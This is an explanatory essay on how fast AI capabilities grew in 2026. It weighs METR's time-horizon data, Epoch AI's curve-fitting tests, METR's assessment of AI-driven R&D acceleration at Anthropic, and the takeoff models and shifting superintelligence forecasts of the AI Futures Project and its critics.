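*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's series again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar figure. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Reaching a 40-hour week by September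 2026 would take just under three doublings in ten months, or about one every three and a half months.

The doubling time of 3.6 months is about half that in the 2025 paper, so the rate has clearly changed. But 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that progress has slowed, but these figures are no evidence that the doubling time kept falling during 2026.

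### Weaknesses of the time horizon

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and the newest models can do most of the short ones. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The measurements are therefore very uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from under three hours to over twelve. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

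The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people whose times METR uses know as little about the project as a new hire would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

The November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works best when a computer can check the answer.

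Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam infers from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If this gap were constant, benchmarks would overstate the horizons, but the doubling time would be unaffected. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months of data from one company can't establish a different trend, and, as Naam discusses, some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone. A longer series of this kind would show whether the acceleration extends beyond tests.

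### Comparing curves with and without a limiting date

In the 2025 paper, METR also found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbola. But that test covered models only up to March 2025, when few models from the faster period existed.

A year later, the research group Epoch AI ran a broader test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: METR's time horizons; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For time horizons, it fitted the curves to the logarithm, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

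| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon | Doubling time | Limiting date |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant | None |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Changes once | None |
| Line with at most one bend | Changes at most once | None |
| Log-augmented line, quadratic or power law | Keeps falling | None |
| Exponential | Keeps falling | None |
| Hyperbola | Falls to zero | Yes |

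Ord gives two examples of superexponential growth without a limiting date. In the first, a measure grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, which matches the quadratic curve. The second is the x log x curve, which matches the exponential.

Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

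On three of the four measures, the pair of straight lines did best, with one line for reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of rate would have been hard to detect.

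This test comes closer than any other published test to checking the limit claim against AI data, and a model without a limiting date fit best. The margin was narrow. Several faster-growing curves fit almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. A hyperbola with a distant limit also looks nearly straight over a few years, so no test on such a short series could rule one out.

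An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. In its work on combining benchmarks, Epoch AI looked for accelerations with a single starting point, and it notes that real ones might be more continuous.

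An ECI point has no natural meaning. In the kind of statistical model behind these indexes, the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the AI's ability and the question's difficulty. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, so the scale is logarithmic, like chess ratings. The essay *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A near-doubling from 8 points to 15 shows that progress sped up on this scale, but the ratio would be different on another reasonable scale.

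### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these series shows why progress sped up. If the cause was the one-time discovery of reasoning models, there is no reason to expect another speed-up, but there may be many more if AI is now helping to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated whether AI was helping in this way at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

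METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the amount of computation used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try the models. Anthropic could decline the team's requests.

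The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

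The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks and compares progress in October 2026 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9x, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. The AECI may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The difference matters to anyone using the 2x figure, because a 1.4x speed-up could easily come from ordinary variation in the pace of research. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the newest models already get most of the questions right.

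All these numbers measure a change in the rate of progress between two periods. They support the claim that progress sped up, at least at Anthropic. They can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second period, because each uses an average over that whole period.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems couldn't yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers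 described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

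Because of the redactions, the public has only one disputed index and must otherwise rely on METR's word. The conclusion could still be correct, and METR had little reason to exaggerate it.

Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

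Some Anthropic staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, up to 12x, but they were probably estimating something else. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If methods contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

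Better methods require compute to test ideas as well as researchers' work. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires a labor uplift of four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about 10x because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong, and the agreement with the staff polls is weak support because METR gave those polls little weight.

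### A late speed-up at one company

A LessWrong user offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the frontier of the ECI started rising about twice as fast, mainly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Both changes were sudden, with a fairly straight trend before and after. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 change, because AI agents weren't good enough then. So nostalgebraist asks whether reasoning training also caused Anthropic's speed-up, a year later than OpenAI's.

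On this account, what looked like two speedups at the frontier was one speedup at each of two companies. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025, but it conflicts with the 80% figure for the current pace. The evidence that might show which is right is in the redacted part of METR's report.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speedup from Anthropic's 1.7x to 1.9x. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Any part of the 1.9x that a one-time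 jump explains is not evidence of a faster rate.

If Anthropic merely caught up, its pace should stay near the new level for the next year or two, but if AI is causing most of the speedup, the pace may keep rising as the models improve. By Cotra's reasoning, though, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at 2x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but METR's details on that point are also redacted.

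### Research skill, research share and solved problems

Other measurements from late 2026 cover particular parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. A model designed the experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at the start was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

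This is directly relevant to the mechanism, since experiments use much of the compute that limits AI research. But a constant three-month doubling time is exponential growth, and the series contains only about three doublings, too few to show whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That share doubled at least 4.7 times in six months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%, so its growth has to slow regardless of the pace of research. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

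Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Solved mathematics problems are harder to dismiss as mere activity. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The rate rose from an average of less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year, by far the largest change of rate in this section.

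The number of problems solved each year can rise abruptly and later fall to zero while models improve at a constant rate, so it doesn't show that AI improved 64 times as fast. If many famous problems are of similar difficulty, steady progress will solve few of them until models reach that difficulty and then many at once. Companies also choose when to try their models on open problems and when to publish. And at 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems would run out in about thirteen months.

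### A limiting date from a count of papers

In early 2026, Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI and published a countdown to the date when the fit goes to infinity, a Tuesday in July 2034. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) is partly a joke, but it shows clearly how fitting a curve can produce such a date.

The five measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. For each of them, Pedersen used the simple hyperbola plus a constant:

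y = k/(T − t) + c

Pedersen first looked for one limiting date T that suited all five measures, but this failed. The best T was always as late as the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant limit is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen then fitted each measure separately and kept only those with a best fit at some finite T, which left only the count of papers. Removing any other measure doesn't change the resulting date, but removing the paper count moves it back to the latest date the search allowed.

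So the limiting date applies to what researchers write about AI, as Pedersen acknowledges by calling it a singularity in human attention. A fashionable word can spread through a field faster and faster for a few years without any change in the pace of the technology. Anyone who searches several series and keeps the one with a limiting date is also likely to find such a series by chance.

Pedersen concludes that the machines themselves are improving at a constant rate, but the other four measures are poor evidence for that. MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and were already near the top. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, so a straight line means exponential growth. Copilot's share had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable constants fits them perfectly for any limiting date. The time between releases is the most relevant of the four because it directly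 measures whether intervals are shrinking, and it gave no limiting date either.

After publication, a reader noticed that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, and the limiting date stayed the same to the millisecond.

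## Models of how long AI would take to go from human level to superhuman

Researchers forecast whether AI research will keep speeding up once AI does most of it by modeling the feedback from better AI to faster research. A year or two of faster progress can't show this. The models differ a lot in detail, but in most of them, whether the intervals between milestones shrink depends on one number.

### The condition for shrinking intervals

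Let A be the research ability of AI, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = kAᵐ

where k and m are constants. This is the family of curves that includes exponential and hyperbolic growth, with research ability as the growing quantity. The time A takes to grow from some level a to 2a is

doubling time = a^(1−m) × (2^(1−m) − 1)/(k(1 − m))

for any m except 1. Only the first factor depends on the starting level, so each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the last, and the intervals shrink towards a limiting date only when m is greater than 1.

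Here are four cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| m | Interval ratio | First three doublings, months | Time to grow a thousandfold | Limiting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years | after 24 months |
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 12, 9.7, 7.9 | 4.7 years | after about 64 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | none |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 12, 12.9, 13.8 | 14 years | none |

The intervals in the last row lengthen, but ability still grows a thousandfold in 14 years. So a model can forecast AI far beyond human level within a couple of decades even if it has no limiting date.

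### What m stands for

Two effects work against each other each time A doubles. The AI systems get through more research in a month, but the next improvement is harder to find because they have already made the easier ones. In symbols, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra research labor speeds up discovery. It is 1 if twice the labor gives twice the discoveries, and lower if researchers also need something else, such as computers for experiments. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives dA/dt, so

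m = 1 + λ − β

and the intervals shrink only if λ is greater than β. Yudkowsky's halving series is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. If λ is 1 and each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, m is 1.3.

Nobody can measure m directly, since AI doesn't yet do all of the research. In Forethought's paper on software intelligence explosions, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated it mainly from how quickly developers have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. They gave a probability of about 60% that progress would keep accelerating, which is roughly the probability that m is above 1. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses instead on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group's estimate changed a great deal from the model it had published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*.

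| Model | Median interval ratio | Equivalent m | Chance that intervals shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff model, April 2025 | about 0.7 | about 1.5 | – |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | about 1.2 | about 0.7 | 38% |
| Davidson and Houlden | – | – | about 60% |

The figures for the AI Futures Model describe a special case in which only research taste improves, while computing power and coding ability stay fixed. In practice, gains in computing power and coding would also help, so the model's intervals can shrink even when this ratio is somewhat above 1. The group's two models differ mostly because the newer one uses a lower estimate of how fast AI gains research taste. That estimate draws on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

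The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the same forecasters moved from one side to the other in eight months. The existing data are too weak to rule an intelligence explosion in or out, and the split in estimates doesn't mean that one is as likely as not.

Two older models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, cover the approach to human level. Both use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing is needed to train AGI. They split research into many tasks, assume AI takes over a growing share of them, and calculate how much sooner AGI arrives as a result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding this feedback from AI to research moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally gave 2040 and now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing and algorithms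 have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. GATE gives 2034.

So correcting the inputs moved the date about as much as adding the feedback did. Neither model provides much information about the interval after AGI, and the AI Futures Project notes that the models' developers don't claim to model that period well.

### The need for experiments

The main objection to a rapid explosion is that AI systems doing research need computers to test their ideas. A company could run a million of these systems and still have only enough chips for a few hundred large experiments at a time.

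This lowers λ in the formula. If labor and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, λ is one half. The intervals then shrink only if each doubling requires less than about 1.4 times as much research effort as the last, rather than less than twice as much. Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that extra labor can make up for missing experiments without limit. If some questions can only be settled by a large training run, extra labor eventually adds nothing.

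One reply is that better researchers learn more from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures Project puts so much weight on research taste. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, which supports this reply. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Companies also keep buying chips, and the model accounts for this.

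Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and James Tillman, raises a harder problem. Some of the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), pay off only at large scale. An AI with a small experiment budget could test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it. Good taste helps only if the AI can predict which ideas will work better at a scale it hasn't tried. Tillman and Davidson say that AI companies have the data to settle these questions, and they argue for making it public.

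A company that finds a better method also has to train a new model before it benefits fully, so training time sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. The AI Futures Project's model left this out at first. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added it in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that some unmodeled delay would stretch the period from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months.

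The intelligence explosion would eventually reach a limit. One estimate of how efficient AI could become relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing computing between a model's size and its training data. The rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which Tillman finds doubtful. If the limit is lower than this estimate, the intervals between milestones could still shrink at first, but there would be fewer of them.

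### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Many readers mistook the scenario for the team's central forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so the scenario was closer to an 80th-percentile case for speed.

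The accompanying timeline model forecast when a "superhuman coder", an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, would arrive. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thought would be enough, then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up the research.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code in 2025 and published a long critique, which mainly disputed the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability each to exponential growth and to a superexponential curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The critique plotted a second superexponential curve with the same number of adjustable constants, and both fitted the data closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

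The choice of curve can also make other disagreements seem unimportant. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought six weeks would be enough. From the model's starting point of 15 minutes, those thresholds are about 16 and 10 doublings away. With a constant doubling time, the ten-year threshold adds more than six doubling times to the wait. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it adds only 1.7 times the length of the first doubling. Two forecasters whose thresholds differ eightyfold would then predict similar dates because of the shrinking doubling times.

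The critique also found that every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimates had wide error bars. It found that the model had been tested little against past data and that parts of the written description didn't match the code. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication. He accepted some of it and promised changes to the description, but disagreed with titotal about method.

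Some of the critique applies to any forecast of an unprecedented event, because forecasters have to guess the parameters. The point about curves is more damaging because acceleration was an assumption of the model, so its early dates couldn't count as evidence for acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The December 2025 model replaced the AI 2027 one and has three stages.

| Stage | Milestone at the end | What sets the length of the stage |
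|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated coder: AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff | Growth in computing and staff; the trend in time horizons; help from AI along the way |
| 2 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | How much automated coding speeds up research; how good AI's research taste already is, and how fast it improves |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find; growth in computing |

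The paper defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, comes between SAR and superintelligence, and is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all such tasks.

The model tracks "effective compute", the computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Human programmers, AI programmers and experiments together raise that efficiency. Higher effective compute makes AI better at coding and research, which helps raise efficiency further. The program runs the model many times with different parameter values. Its developers say that only some of these values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

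In some runs, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others progress slows and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power. With Lifland's parameter values, the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. Lifland used his judgment to raise these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

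### Five forecasts in twenty months

The team has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. The milestones in the table aren't all the same, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, automated coder | 2032, automated coder |
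| April 2026 | Mid-2028, automated coder | Mid-2030, automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027, automated coder | January 2030, automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027, SAR | 2027, SAR |

The December delay came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median values, the old version gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The largest part of the difference, about two years, came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so if AI doubled the speed of research and never improved again, software would progress twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from early AI. Slower growth in computing and staff added about a year, as did the need for experiments and various changes to parameters.

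The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding than they had expected. They cut their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

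By August the team had doubts about using time horizons at all, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2x, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for an automated coder at 20x. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder in May 2028.

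The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought its method biased the estimate downward. Staff at Anthropic reported 4x in April. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2x gives 2029 and 4x gives September 2027.

Lifland and colleagues found it "somewhat encouraging" that this method gave dates similar to those from time horizons and company revenue. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and three months later their forecasts had moved well away from those dates.

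### The surprise of November 2026

The November change followed a report on Anthropic in which METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined these judgments in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had scored overall progress as slower than the scenario.

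In August, the team had considered this very unlikely. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November. Kokotajlo had also given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, everyone on the team thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

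They used several methods to get there.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the growing effect of each benchmark point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
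| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so the progress they project may be too slow. But most of the evidence behind the table comes from one company, and some of it from that company's staff rating their own productivity. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates are too early.

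The last row discards every simulated future that didn't match what happened in November and takes the date of SAR from the few that remain. Those runs have unusually aggressive parameters, and if the model got November wrong because its structure is wrong, there is no particular reason to trust them about 2027. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later.

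It also matters how strongly METR's report supports the 1.7x figure. As an invented example, suppose someone trusted the August model completely, gave 1.7x a prior chance of 4%, and thought the report ten times as likely if the true figure was that high as if it was lower. They should now put the chance at about 29%. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3x. The team never trusted the August model that much, which is a fair reason to move further towards 1.7x, but also a reason not to rely on the model's output for February 2027.

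Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about what went wrong and call their account highly preliminary. They consider both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure, and the first possible cause they list concerns coding by AI that is close to the automated-coder milestone. They are more confident that each recent benchmark gain must have sped up research more than earlier gains did. If so, the December fix probably overcorrected, since its largest single effect was to lower the model's estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated.

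### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the same report without a large model. Cotra starts from a doubled pace of progress, arrives at a labor uplift of perhaps 10x, and compares this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less because they would get in each other's way.

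The labor uplift needed depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments. If methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast and the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by 2.5², or about 6 times. If labor counts for two-thirds, it has to speed up about 4 times, and if it counts for one-third, nearly 16 times. With equal weights, doubling the computing for experiments halves the labor uplift needed.

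Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound. Better AI speeds up researchers further, they build better AI sooner, and a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". The equation at the start of this section shows where a figure like that can come from. When m is greater than 1, the growth rate of A is

1/((m − 1)(T − t))

so it doubles each time half of the remaining time has passed, whatever the value of m. If the pace of progress has doubled over the past year, the limit is one year away. More generally, if the pace has risen from 1x to P over a year, the limit is 1/(P − 1) years away.

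| Rise in pace over the past year | Time to the limit | Limiting date, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.3 years | Early 2030 |
| 1.4x | 2.5 years | Spring 2029 |
| 1.7x | 1.4 years | Early 2028 |
| 2x | 1 year | Late 2027 |
| 3x | 6 months | Spring 2027 |

METR's range of 1.3x to 3x therefore gives limiting dates that span almost three years. The larger uncertainty is whether there is a limit at all, because the formula assumes that AI caused the whole rise in pace and that each further gain will raise the pace again.

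The same calculation would have failed once already. Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Someone who noticed this in April 2025 and attributed it to a feedback loop would have put the limit in about June 2026. The speedup more likely came from the arrival of reasoning models, which raised the pace once.

Cotra's argument therefore depends most on the compounding step. The calculation above doesn't use the 10x uplift, and knowing today's uplift exactly wouldn't reveal m. Finding m would require measuring how uplift rises as AI improves and comparing that with how fast ideas are getting harder to find. The uplift still matters, because if it were far below what Cotra's steps require, AI couldn't have caused most of the speed-up, and there would be much less to compound.

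### Doubts about the uplift

Karthik Tadepalli makes this case in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), which partly retracts an earlier article that had largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computing for experiments. If computing for experiments were at twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24x faster even with no change in the help from AI, according to a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing, so Tadepalli expects the added computing to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labor does.

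Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, because he assumes a team has to be about fifty times larger to work seven times as fast. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of about 1.3x, and progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

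The comparison isn't quite fair to Cotra, because the OpenAI answers come from a different company and leave out whatever GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, contributed. For this or other reasons, Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3x. The question is still better than asking people to estimate a multiple, since it makes them name something they would give up. Anthropic could easily ask its staff the same question.

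Google's recovery is another reason for doubt. Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind by mid-2026, but its Gemini 4 models caught up, even though the company's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI determined which company leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still trail on unreleased models, and copying a leader is usually easier than leading, so this is weak evidence at best.

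Ramez Naam, who makes the case against runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), has also compared forecasts with data on real work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the AI 2027 scenario implies time horizons more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. A constant gap of this size would equal about seven doublings, or more than two years if each doubling takes four months. The gap matters less for the AI Futures Model than it did, since the August version no longer depends on time horizons alone.

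### From AI research to everything else

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position, putting the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. He thinks people are right to shorten their forecasts but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also asks why they changed their forecasts only after METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months.

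Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, persuaded him that AI research would go the same way. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, it will fit so much progress into a year that expert-level AI in every field will follow soon after.

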